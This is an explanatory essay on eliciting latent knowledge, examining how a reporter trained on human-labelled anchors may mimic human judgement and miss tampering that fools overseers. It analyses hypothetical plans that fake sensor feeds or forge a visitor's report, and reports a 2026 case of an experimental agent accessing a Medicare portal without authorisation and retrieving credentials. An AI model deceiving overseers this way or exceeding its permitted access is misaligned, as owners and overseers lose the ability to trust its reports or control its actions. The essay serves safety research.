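# Translating between human and AI world models where no shared observation exists: hidden tampering and machine-only concepts

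## Two world models and the map fitted between them

A world model is an agent's internal picture of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next. People have world models, and so do many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn theirs from data. The two models may have different parts. Translating between them means turning what an AI system has computed about a situation into statements a person can understand, such as "the door is locked" or "the camera shows what is really in front of it". The usual method is to collect situations that both the person and the AI system have observed and fit a mapping to them. This becomes difficult when the AI system represents something people cannot observe. For example, it may represent a break-in that leaves the camera picture unchanged, and no example its overseers can label will show how to translate that fact. Researchers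 in AI safety study this problem mostly under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

### World models and internal states

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, where they can try out an action before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the modern term to him. The term is now used more loosely, and Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Zhu defines the term broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and so helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

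Both works start from the partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability p(o | s). The agent usually can't observe s directly, and many states can produce the same observation (a photograph of a closed safe looks the same whether the safe is full or empty). A competent agent therefore has to keep a belief about the current state and revise it as observations arrive. For this reason, the Shanghai team does not equate a world model with a predictor of pixels.

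A neural network represents the belief as numbers. It turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate values, called activations, make up its internal state, z. Some world models forecast the next observation directly, while others, as Zhu explains, forecast how z will change. In both kinds the entries of z are unlabeled, so an engineer can print them all and still not know which, if any, represent the contents of the safe. A forecast image is easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence about the model that produced it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a plausible video of the future does not show that the model has captured the effects of a robot's actions.

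Reading z can be more useful than looking at the world directly because the machine may be the better observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. In their example, a drone streams data from its camera and laser range-finder to a human operator. The operator receives all the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the clouds of laser points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the size and shape of the objects around it. The operator would like to ask the drone about these objects, but developers cannot directly check an answer about something latent for them, so they cannot directly reward a correct one in training.

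### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it.

The system chooses its actions using a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People watch forecast videos and say whether they like the outcome, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast the second model scores highest.

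Many of the sequences are too intricate for the owner to follow step by step, so the owner judges them by the video. A plan that stops the burglar ends with a video of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture of the room. All of these plans get top marks, and nothing in the search favours the one that keeps the diamond, even if nobody designed the system to deceive. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, one reader restated the difficulty as partial observability: the person who labels the outcome cannot tell good states from bad states that look good, and controlling the observation may be easier than controlling everything else. According to a reply in the same thread, the problem may get worse as tasks become more ambitious, because the tasks get harder to achieve while faking a good picture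 takes about the same effort.

The system should still contain the information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues reason that a predictor that correctly forecasts the video after complicated tampering must have taken the tampering into account. They say they have no formal definition of "knowing", so they work with a list of signs. Two of these signs are that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this feature improves the model's performance on its task.

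A participant in the ARC thread objected to this argument on the grounds that once the sensors merely replay a simulated room, a model could treat that state exactly as it treats the genuine one, leaving no difference to elicit. The reply was that the model had to reason about the tampering to predict that the vault would enter the tampered state at all. That seems right for a predictor that follows events in order, but it is less certain for one that has only learned that videos from this vault end with a diamond.

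ELK is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot observe. Christiano and colleagues want a system trained this way to run about as fast as the original and do the original job about as well. Above all, it should never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. They consider only plain questions about the outside world, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" That question qualifies even if the thief used a technology that no human understands, because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

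### Anchors, maps and reporters

Their first proposal is to attach a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in plain language. A weak AI would operate the vault, so that people could tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. The examples would include some very obvious attempts at tampering. They would then train the reporter to give the answers that people give, and hope that it continues to answer truthfully when events become too complicated for people to judge.

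Each of these training episodes is an *anchor*, a situation that both the machine and the human have observed, so it pairs the machine's internal state with the human's judgement. A *translation map* is a function from the machine's internal states to the human's states or answers, and we fit it to the anchors. A reporter is a translation map that also takes a question as input.

The word "anchor" has been used before in work on comparing neural networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, trained the same small network several times on the same images of handwritten digits and got a differently arranged internal space each time. To make such spaces comparable, they described every item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, the anchors. When the data come from two domains, they use matched pairs,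 or "parallel anchors". They tested the method on two collections of English word vectors from different sources. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in raw form and 0.86 when described by their similarity to 300 anchor words.

One can also fit a map outright. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, trained pairs of world models separately on different views of the same scenes, then looked for the matrix W that minimises

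Σ ‖z₂ − W z₁‖²

over paired observations, where z₁ and z₂ are the two models' internal states for the same scene. On pairs held back from the fitting, one such matrix carried the states of the first model into those of the second fairly well. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) fits maps of the same family between different models on a shared set of anchor texts. The vocabulary varies. Zhang and colleagues say "alignment map", a term that *Parasite Features* (2026) gives to a learned, invertible function that exposes the variables a network encodes, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) speaks of an "abstraction map" from a network's states to those of an algorithm.

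When one of the parties is a person, there is no z that an engineer can copy out, so the second half of each pair is a judgement that reflects whatever the person doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues also assume that paired states are available with limited noise and that both models have learned the same predictive factors, which may not hold for a person. Pairs are easy to collect from two cameras on one car, but an owner who cannot detect a theft will supply the wrong judgement.

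Tools that resemble reporters already exist. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. These oracles are also learned maps and share their weaknesses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training an oracle on the activations of models that keep a secret word can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts.

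### Two reporters that give the same answers

To explore what training on easy episodes might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads off its prediction for the second part. The human's net has different nodes. A human labeller sees the whole video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from the nodes relevant to the question.

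The report concedes that real networks are messier, but argues that a training method meant to work whatever the predictor looks like inside should also work in a case this tidy.

Training could produce a reporter called the *direct translator*, which computes the value of each node in the human's net by applying a function to nodes in the predictor's net. Suppose the human has a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point (x, y, z) in space that records what is there. The function searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human's three values covers that location. It doesn't use the predicted video, so if the diamond has left the building, the answer is that it has left, even if the video looks fine.

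The *human simulator* instead extracts only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then runs the human's own inference on them to work out what a person would conclude. In the report's words, the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe", while the human simulator fills in what the human "would believe" on seeing that video and those actions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this pair to set up the problem.

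Let v(z) be the video and actions that the predictor's state z contains, let h be the human's way of drawing conclusions from them, and let g be the correct translation of z into human terms. The direct translator computes g(z), and the human simulator computes h(v(z)). When the human has judged an anchor correctly, g(z) = h(v(z)), so the two reporters give the same answer. If all the labels are correct, the reporters therefore agree on every anchor in the training set, however many there are. Where a label is mistaken, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

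Training might not produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the simplest way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor has already computed. But the translating reporter and the human simulator have the same loss (the error that training minimises), so they argue that the data give no reason to expect one over the other. If training does produce the human simulator, the owner is no better off, because a plan that fools the owner will also make the reporter answer wrongly.

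### Fit, test and certificate

Someone who has trained a reporter will want evidence that it can be trusted, and different kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. A good fit means that the map makes small errors on the anchors used to fit it. A passed test means that it also makes small errors on situations held back from the fitting. Testing on held-back situations guards against a map that has memorised its training data. But somebody had to label those situations too, so they are also anchors, and a human simulator passes the test.

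This limit on testing is familiar. *Provably safe systems* (2023) notes that evaluations can prove that problems exist but never that they don't. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour under test and different behaviour elsewhere. Its theorem concerns models whose behaviour depends on whether they are under evaluation. The limit also applies to the human simulator, which has no need to detect evaluation because it follows one rule everywhere, and that rule happens to give true answers wherever anyone can check.

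A *certificate* is a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the map's error on a named set of states stays below a stated bound. The idea is similar to the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which calls for a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a probabilistic bound, that a system meets a safety specification with respect to a world model. A certificate may therefore be weak, but it must specify which states it covers and what it assumes.

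A test can sometimes put a limit on a reporter's error rate. Suppose a reporter answers 1,000 independently drawn questions without error, and the true answers are beyond doubt. Then, with 95% confidence, its error rate on further questions drawn in the same way is below about 0.3%. This limit applies to the average over one source of questions, and it may not hold if the source changes. The source changes in the SmartVault because the search picks the action sequences that score best, including sequences unlike anything the weak AI tried. The states that matter most for safety are *critical states*, where a wrong translation would hide serious harm. The clearest example is undetectable tampering, which leaves the owner's observations and conclusions the same as if all were well. A sample labelled by the owner either omits such states or includes them with the wrong label.

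So an owner can have a reporter with a perfect fit and a perfect test record and still not know whether it computes g(z) or h(v(z)). To find out, the owner might stage thefts and label them from the thief's side, look for a structural difference inside the network, or argue from assumptions about what training tends to find. The first option, which adds anchors, is the most direct, but how far the owner can use it depends on why the anchor for a critical state is missing.

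## What makes a state impossible to show to both parties

To anchor a theft, an owner needs it to happen while the machine is running, so that there is an internal state z to record, and needs to describe it correctly in words. A state of the world is *unanchorable* if the owner has no procedure that reliably produces both a recorded state and a correct description with the sensors, understanding and budget available. The procedure has to be reliable because an owner who labels videos by tossing a coin will get some hidden thefts right but can't tell which ones.

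The definition applies to kinds of state, since no single moment can be repeated. Whether an anchor exists can therefore depend on how finely the kinds are divided. For example, theft includes both a burglary with a crowbar and one that exploits a flaw in the camera's memory chips that no engineer has found. The owner can stage the first but doesn't know how to stage the second, so there may be an anchor for theft in general but none for the dangerous kind.

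A correct anchor needs both a true label and a machine whose internal state reflects the fact. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they get an offside call wrong and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but mistaken. If a reporter is in the referee's position, a label that is true of the match is still a bad translation of the machine's internal state z, because z implies the opposite.

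### Missing pairs, false labels and missing concepts

Sometimes no pair exists. The weak AI that generates the training episodes may never have produced the state, or the state may be too expensive to produce. Some states are too dangerous to produce on purpose. For example, to record the predictor's internal state while a plan is poisoning the owner, someone would have to let the plan run.

In other cases the pair exists, but the human's label is false. For example, the camera replays yesterday's footage, and the owner watches it and writes "safe". In the data set, this entry looks exactly like a good anchor.

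A machine's state may also have no human counterpart, because no human concept fits what the machine represents. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that attributes influenza to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If the overseers ask whether miasma was present at a party, the right answer isn't obvious. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the developers and the AI system share one set of variables.

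A false label does more damage than a missing one. Suppose an owner labels 10,000 episodes, and the camera was replaying old footage in five of them. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in those five, so it agrees with only 9,995 labels. The human simulator reports what the video shows and agrees with all 10,000. If the owner had left those five episodes unlabeled, both reporters would have agreed with all 9,995 remaining labels.

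A tie leaves room for other influences. Training often favours simpler functions, and one can write that preference as a penalty, so that training minimises

(number of disagreements with the labels) + λC

where C measures how complex the reporter is and λ sets how much complexity counts. With no false labels, the direct translator wins if it is simpler than the human simulator by any margin. With k false labels of this kind it wins only if

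λ(C_simulator − C_translator) > k.

More data of the same quality makes this worse. If the owner collects ten times as many episodes and the camera fools the owner at the same rate, k becomes 50 while the left-hand side does not change. The human simulator would also rank first in a test on held-out episodes with the same flaw. The direct translator's disagreements would look like errors, although an owner who investigated them might find the tampering.

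Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If a tired labeller occasionally presses the wrong button, the mistake penalises both reporters equally, because nothing in z predicts it. The replayed footage fools the labeller in a regular way, which a reporter can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove a result about learnable mistakes, and they note that honesty may still be the best policy when mistakes are noisy.

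Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, the error rate in the labels must be well below 1 in 10,000. If errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 labels are right is about 37% at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 90% at 1 in 100,000.

To get there, they suggest having the owner penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, and having an AI critic point out how a human judgement might be wrong, so that the human withdraws it. Both methods remove doubtful labels, which turns a false pair into a missing one. By the calculation above, that is a gain, even though the owner then has no anchor for the state. But undetectable tampering gives the owner no reason to doubt a label, so the critic would have to raise the doubt.

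Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Christiano and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem earlier, focuses on data quality and expects poor data to cause problems in sufficiently powerful systems. They rank data errors second because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels. Their ranking makes sense for someone designing a training method, but an owner with a fixed data set and a camera that may already have been fooled has more reason to agree with Yudkowsky.

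### Neptune, the drone and the deadline

Some missing or false anchors are easier to repair than others. Some states are unobserved only because nobody has looked. Others are unobservable with present means, and looking won't help until someone builds an instrument or learns to interpret the data. A state would be unobservable in principle if no instrument or amount of learning could ever reveal it.

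Friedl and colleagues give a historical example of a fact that stopped being hidden. Neptune is too faint for the naked eye, but astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and inferred that another planet existed and where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. In Friedl and colleagues' formalism, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Neptune itself had not changed, so "latent" and "unanchorable" both describe what an observer has access to at a given time.

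The example also shows that a latent fact can be anchored. Before anyone had seen Neptune, an astronomer could have written down its position to within about a degree, which is good enough for many questions. The inference worked because Neptune pulled on Uranus and nothing cancelled the pull. A missing diamond should likewise change the camera's picture, but a thief who has tampered with the camera cancels that change.

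In the drone example, the obstacle is understanding, because the operator receives the drone's laser range-finder (LiDAR) data but can't read them. A second range-finder would only add more clouds of points. Software that draws surfaces through the points would help, and so would measuring the object by hand. According to Friedl and colleagues, the object's true size and shape are latent for the drone too. The operator already has the concepts "large" and "round" and lacks only a reliable way to tell whether they apply to the object.

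It is hard to find a fact that the machine knows but that is permanently unobservable in principle. The machine must have got the fact from somewhere, perhaps a sensor reading, a pattern in past data or the sequence of actions it was given. All of these are physical records that a person could in principle inspect. In the SmartVault, the predictor works out the tampering from the action sequence, which the owner can print but can't follow. However, if someone overwrites the only log, a fact that anyone could once have checked may become impossible to recover.

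So the permanent class may be nearly empty. That does not help the owner much, because the argument against relying on anchors needs something weaker. Let t_h be the last moment at which a correct answer would still prevent the harm, and let t_a be the earliest moment by which the owner could have obtained a correct anchor and refitted the map. The owner is in trouble whenever

t_a > t_h

and t_a does not have to be infinite. Astronomers could wait for Neptune, since no disaster depended on finding it by a certain date. The owner of the vault has to approve or reject a plan tonight.

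A late anchor may still help with the next theft of the same kind, and a business that can afford to lose one diamond may learn a lot from losing it. But a late anchor doesn't help if the first loss is irreparable or the next theft uses a different method.

### Why a search tends to find the hidden failures

None of this shows that any critical states are unanchorable. The states that can't be labelled may be mostly harmless. But if even one critical state has no anchor, a certificate meant to cover every critical state can't rest on anchors alone. How much danger follows depends on how often such states come up.

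The main reason to expect these states to come up often is how the SmartVault chooses its plans. Suppose, for illustration, that the search examines a million plans. In 1,000 of them, the diamond stays on its pedestal and the video looks right. In ten, the diamond is gone but the video looks just as right. The rest fail visibly. A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a hidden theft. But the search discards the visible failures, so about 1% of the remaining 1,010 plans are hidden thefts.

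Now suppose burglars improve until only five plans stop them, while the ten fakes still fool the owner. Two thirds of the plans that look good are now hidden thefts, though no plan has become more deceptive. If the forecasts are accurate, the search removes every harmful plan the owner would recognize as harmful, so the owner misjudges every harmful plan that gets through.

Accidents rarely have this effect. Christiano and colleagues list ways people could look safe on camera without being safe. The data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointed at a moving picture, or the figures in front of it may be automata built to resemble people. They observe that each scene looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. A photodetector that fails by itself is more likely to leave a dark patch. The selection argument therefore applies much more to systems that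 optimise for an overseer's approval than to equipment that breaks.

It also has a gap, because the search selects plans that look good on the evidence that enters the score, and the owner may have other evidence. If the score depends only on the video, the search does not select for plans that fool a jeweller who tests the stone every month, so the jeweller can supply a correct anchor afterwards. If the owner added the jeweller's forecast report to the score, that would remove plans the jeweller would catch, but the search could then pick plans that deceive the jeweller.

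Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. They still recommend installing many independent sensors, but say that if this works it is "at best an empirical contingency". A check is more useful for producing anchors if the owner keeps it out of the optimisation. Even an outside check can stop being useful if the owner keeps retraining the system until the jeweller stops complaining.

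### What counts against the premise

Many disasters are visible in the forecast video. A plan that burns down the vault does as much harm as one that fakes the picture, but the video shows the flames. Visible disasters make hidden states a smaller part of the total danger, but they don't make any hidden state easier to anchor, because a fire the owner can see in the forecast is not a critical state. A fire that starts an hour after the video ends is a harder case, because it becomes visible only after t_h.

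A better objection is that tampering usually leaves records. A case from June 2026 partly supports this. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it got into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

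IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits the unauthorised access and apologises for its handling of the incident.

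OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August, during a review of earlier runs that it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. According to Information Age, the review covered "billions" of runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tips, and the agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon. The Australian side had also missed the intrusion, and an Australian inquiry will examine how, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*.

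This state was unobserved, which is the mildest of the three conditions. To find the access, OpenAI needed only a reason to go back through the runs, not a new instrument or concept. Nobody can read billions of runs closely, so the state counts as "unanchorable" largely because the definition includes a budget. The case also fits the point about deadlines. By August it was too late to prevent the access of 19 June, but the company could still use the episode to recognise a similar one.

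Even after the discovery, the human label in the pair took time to get right. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone who had labelled the episode from the email would have created a false anchor on that point, even though the email came from people who had the records.

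The case is good evidence that an AI system can do something unauthorised and leave enough traces for people to reconstruct it. It is weaker evidence about undetectable tampering, because these accounts describe a model taking data from someone else's server and don't mention it altering the record of its own run, which is what the owner of the vault has to worry about.

Failed attempts can also give warning. The agent failed several times at the health institute before it succeeded at the Medicare portal, and someone watching the run live might have stopped it after those failures. The SmartVault would give less warning because its failures happen inside forecasts. The owner could store and study the rejected plans, which would probably be worthwhile, but the plans rejected for visible tampering are by definition the ones the owner could already recognise.

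Counting known incidents won't settle how common hidden ones are, because the count excludes any incident that left no readable trace. Statisticians can estimate how many incidents a search missed by comparing two independent reviews. If one review finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about five appear in neither. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. Incidents that neither review could have found don't change any of the three numbers, so the estimate stays at 30 however many of them there are.

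## Why agreement on every anchor leaves the critical state undetermined

An owner who has no correct anchor for a hidden theft may still hope that the translation map will handle it. People fit maps in order to use them beyond the data, and they often succeed. But anchors alone can't guarantee success at such a state:

1. Fitting a map to anchors settles its values at the anchors. It settles nothing elsewhere unless one assumes something more.
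2. Several maps agree at every anchor and differ at the critical state.
3. The critical state has no correct anchor, so the owner can't use one to rule out the wrong maps.
4. The anchors alone therefore support no certificate that covers the critical state.

When a fitted map works on new situations, its success depends on something besides the anchors. Perhaps the engineer allowed only straight lines, or training favours simple functions, or the new situations come from the same source as the old ones. An owner may have good reasons to rely on any of these, but then the certificate depends on those reasons too and has to state them.

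The number of maps that agree at every anchor depends on which maps the engineer allows. If the allowed family is small enough, one anchor may leave only one candidate. Reporters are usually neural networks, which can represent a vast range of functions, so many different maps agree at every anchor.

Suppose answers run from 0 ("the diamond is gone") to 1 ("the diamond is here"), and two maps fit every anchor but give 0 and 1 at the critical state. If either map could be the correct translation, a reporter that answers r there could be wrong by r or by 1 − r, so its worst-case error is at least 1/2. The owner could do as well without a reporter by answering 1/2 to every question, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

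The owner sees only an unlabelled list of numbers and doesn't know which lists belong to hidden thefts. So although the diamond is gone by definition in a hidden theft, the owner doesn't know which lists should get the answer "gone".

The fitted map may still happen to be right about the critical state, although agreement on every anchor doesn't guarantee it. Friedl and colleagues prove results on the separate question of which map training tends to produce.

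### A vault with three features

Suppose the machine's internal state has only three features, each equal to 0 or 1. Feature d is 1 if the diamond is present, v is 1 if the video shows a diamond, and c is 1 if there is a visible sign of tampering, such as a dark patch in the picture. The reporter computes a·d + b·v + g·c, and training sets the weights a, b and g. The owner has anchors for the first three situations below.

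| Situation | d | v | c | True answer | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a + b |
| Empty pedestal on video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | b + g |
| Undetectable tampering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |

To fit the anchors, the weights must satisfy a + b = 1 and g = −b. The empty pedestal adds no constraint, because every map of this form gives 0 there. Substituting the two equations into the report leaves

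report = d + b(v − d − c).

On all three anchors, v equals d + c, because the video shows a diamond only if there is one or if someone has visibly tampered with the picture. The bracket is therefore zero, and b has no effect. If b = 0, the report is d, the direct translator. If b = 1, it is v − c, a human simulator that reports a diamond when the video shows one without signs of tampering. Under undetectable tampering the bracket equals 1, so the report is b, which the anchors do not determine.

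Recording the same three situations another 10,000 times would not change this. If the owner recorded an undetectable theft and labelled it "here", that false anchor would force b = 1.

Setting b = 0 by hand works only if the owner knows that the first feature stands for the diamond. If the pedestal lamp was on whenever the diamond was there, the first feature could equally stand for the lamp, and the owner would have no reason to trust that feature over the video.

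Training will produce some value of b anyway. Engineers often add a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which here means minimising (1 − b)² + 2b² and gives b = 1/3. The reporter then answers 1/3 for the hidden theft, which rounds to "gone", the right answer. If the network instead stores the diamond at half strength, as 0 or 0.5, the reporter needs twice the weight on it for the same effect. Training then minimises 4(1 − b)² + 2b² and gets b = 2/3, which rounds to "here", the wrong answer, even though the anchors and their labels are the same. Small random noise in the features acts much like the penalty, so noisier data would also give a definite answer that depends on how strongly the network stores each feature.

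One correctly labeled case of undetectable tampering forces b = 0. Then a = 1 and g = 0, so the map is correct for every combination of the three features.

But a new kind of attack can leave the report undetermined again. Suppose the first feature actually tracks whether a stone that looks like the diamond is on the pedestal, and a fourth feature, n, is 1 if the stone is a fake. None of the anchors involved a fake, so n was 0 in all of them and they don't constrain its weight, h. When a thief leaves a fake, the report is 1 + h, which is correct only if h = −1. A penalty on large weights would set h = 0, and the reporter would wrongly answer that the diamond is here.

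If a state z is a weighted sum of anchor states, z = Σ αᵢzᵢ, every linear map that fits the anchor labels yᵢ gives z the same value, Σ αᵢyᵢ. If z is not such a sum, linear maps that fit the anchors can give it any value. A state with undetectable tampering is not such a sum, because v = d + c holds at every anchor, and therefore in every weighted sum of anchors, but not in that state. Each anchor that is not a weighted sum of the others reduces the number of free weights in the map by one, so determining a linear map on states with 4,000 entries takes 4,000 such anchors. A nonlinear map may need far more.

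### What 3,000 correct answers prove

The owner may not need to know the map everywhere, only that it is rarely wrong. Suppose the owner tests the reporter on 3,000 independently drawn anchors with true labels and finds no error. The 95% upper bound on its error rate ε is then about 0.1%, because the chance of finding no error, (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰, is about 5% at that rate. The bound was about 0.3% for 1,000 questions. As before, it applies only to situations from the same source as the anchors.

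The search described earlier examined a million plans, of which 1,000 kept the diamond safe and ten were hidden thefts. A reporter that is wrong about only those ten is wrong about one in 100,000 plans drawn at random. That rate is well within the bound, and the reporter has a 97% chance of passing the test. But the owner considers only the 1,010 plans that the search selects, and the reporter is wrong about roughly 1% of those, ten times the bound.

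The owner could try to correct for the search. If the search makes no plan more than w times as likely as it was in the test, the error rate after the search is at most wε. Here w is 1,000,000 / 1,010, or about 990, so the corrected bound is 99%.

To bring the corrected bound down to 1%, the owner would need about 297,000 anchors without an error. A random sample of that size contains three hidden thefts on average, and the owner would have to label them correctly. In general, to rule out with 95% confidence an error that affects a share q of situations, the owner needs about 3/q anchors, and about three of these will be situations that the error would affect. The statistical method can therefore cover hidden thefts only if the owner can already anchor them.

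Sampling directly from the plans that survive the search would remove the need for a correction. But the owner would still have to label those plans, and would label the hidden thefts "here", so a human simulator would pass.

### How far an anchor reaches

The owner might argue instead that similar internal states should have similar translations. A map's *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs, makes this precise. Let f be the fitted map and g the correct one, with constants L_f and L*. Let z* be the critical state, z₀ an anchor at distance D from it, and e the fitted map's error at that anchor.

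The gap between f(z*) and g(z*) can't exceed the sum of three smaller gaps: from f(z*) to f(z₀), from f(z₀) to g(z₀), and from g(z₀) to g(z*). This gives

|f(z*) − g(z*)| ≤ e + (L_f + L*)·D.

If the anchor error is 0.05, both constants are 2 and the distance is 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.25. The error on a yes/no answer between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, so this bound is useless.

A bound below 0.5 would be enough, since the answer would then round correctly. With the same constants, that requires an anchor within about 0.11 of the critical state. If the states fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, putting an anchor that close to every state would require more than a billion anchors. Real internal states have thousands of dimensions, though they may occupy only a small part of the space.

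L* is also hard to know. The owner can bound L_f by analysing the reporter's weights, but L* is a property of the translation that the owner is trying to find. Estimating L* from the anchors can give too low a value, even in the three-feature vault, where the anchors with different labels are √2 apart. That distance gives an estimate of about 0.71, but the correct map, d, has a constant of 1.

Closeness to an ordinary night does not help. If the diamond is present at z₀ and gone at z*, the correct map changes by 1 over the distance D, so L*·D is at least 1, and so is the bound. If the predictor represents a hidden theft almost exactly as it represents an ordinary night, the correct map must be very steep between the two.

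A visible theft makes a better anchor, because the true answer is the same as for a hidden theft. With an anchor error of 0.05, the hidden theft's distance from some visible theft must be less than 45% of its distance from the nearest ordinary night. Some networks may satisfy this, since a predictor that keeps careful track of the diamond could represent all thefts in much the same way. But to check the distances, the owner would need the network's internal state for a confirmed hidden theft.

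### Maps that carry over from few anchors

In practice, maps fitted on a few hundred anchors often work on thousands of other items, which is the best evidence for optimism. The method of Moschella and colleagues, from 2022, replaces a network's state x with its similarities to m anchors,

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_m)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating or rescaling the whole space leaves these numbers unchanged. If two networks' spaces differ only in such ways, the anchors give matching descriptions of every other item too.

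In their test on English word vectors, Moschella and colleagues also checked whether they could use the 300 anchors to match a word in one collection, FastText, to the same word among about 20,000 in the other, Word2Vec. They scored each word by the reciprocal of the correct match's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 1/2. The average was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction.

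They also trained a classifier on the states of an English-language network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then applied it, without further training, to Spanish reviews read by a separate Spanish network. With translated reviews as anchors, the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs to 100, was 82.8 on the relative states, compared with 43.7 on the raw ones. With Wikipedia sentences as anchors it was 78.5, so the anchors did not have to resemble the task closely.

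The number and spread of the anchors matter. When Moschella and colleagues kept an image network fixed, classification accuracy rose steadily as they added anchors. If all the anchors were copies of one item, each description would reduce to a single number. In the word-matching test from FastText to Word2Vec, the score fell from 0.94 with anchors drawn from the whole vocabulary to 0.84 with anchors drawn from the 1,000 most frequent words. The score from Word2Vec to FastText barely changed.

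Sometimes a computer can find most of the anchors itself. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) started with 15 known word pairs. They chose 285 more words on one side, gave each a random vector as its partner on the other, and then repeatedly matched the two vocabularies and adjusted the partner vectors to improve the match. The score from FastText to Word2Vec rose from 0.11 with the 15 pairs alone to 0.99, higher than the 0.94 from 300 true pairs.

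This result is promising for an owner with few anchors, but the two vocabularies contained the same words, so each word had a correct match. An owner's judgements have no separate entry for an undetectable theft, because the owner has recorded those nights as safe. A procedure that looks for the best match could therefore pair the machine's state for such a theft with "safe".

A newer version places the anchors more carefully. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, build each anchor as a weighted average of shared items. Training chooses the weights, and the same weights apply in every network's space. They also replace the cosine with

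s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average state and Σ describes how the states spread in each direction. In its exact form, this measure doesn't change if one shifts, rotates or stretches the whole space. They use a slightly altered form because it is numerically more stable.

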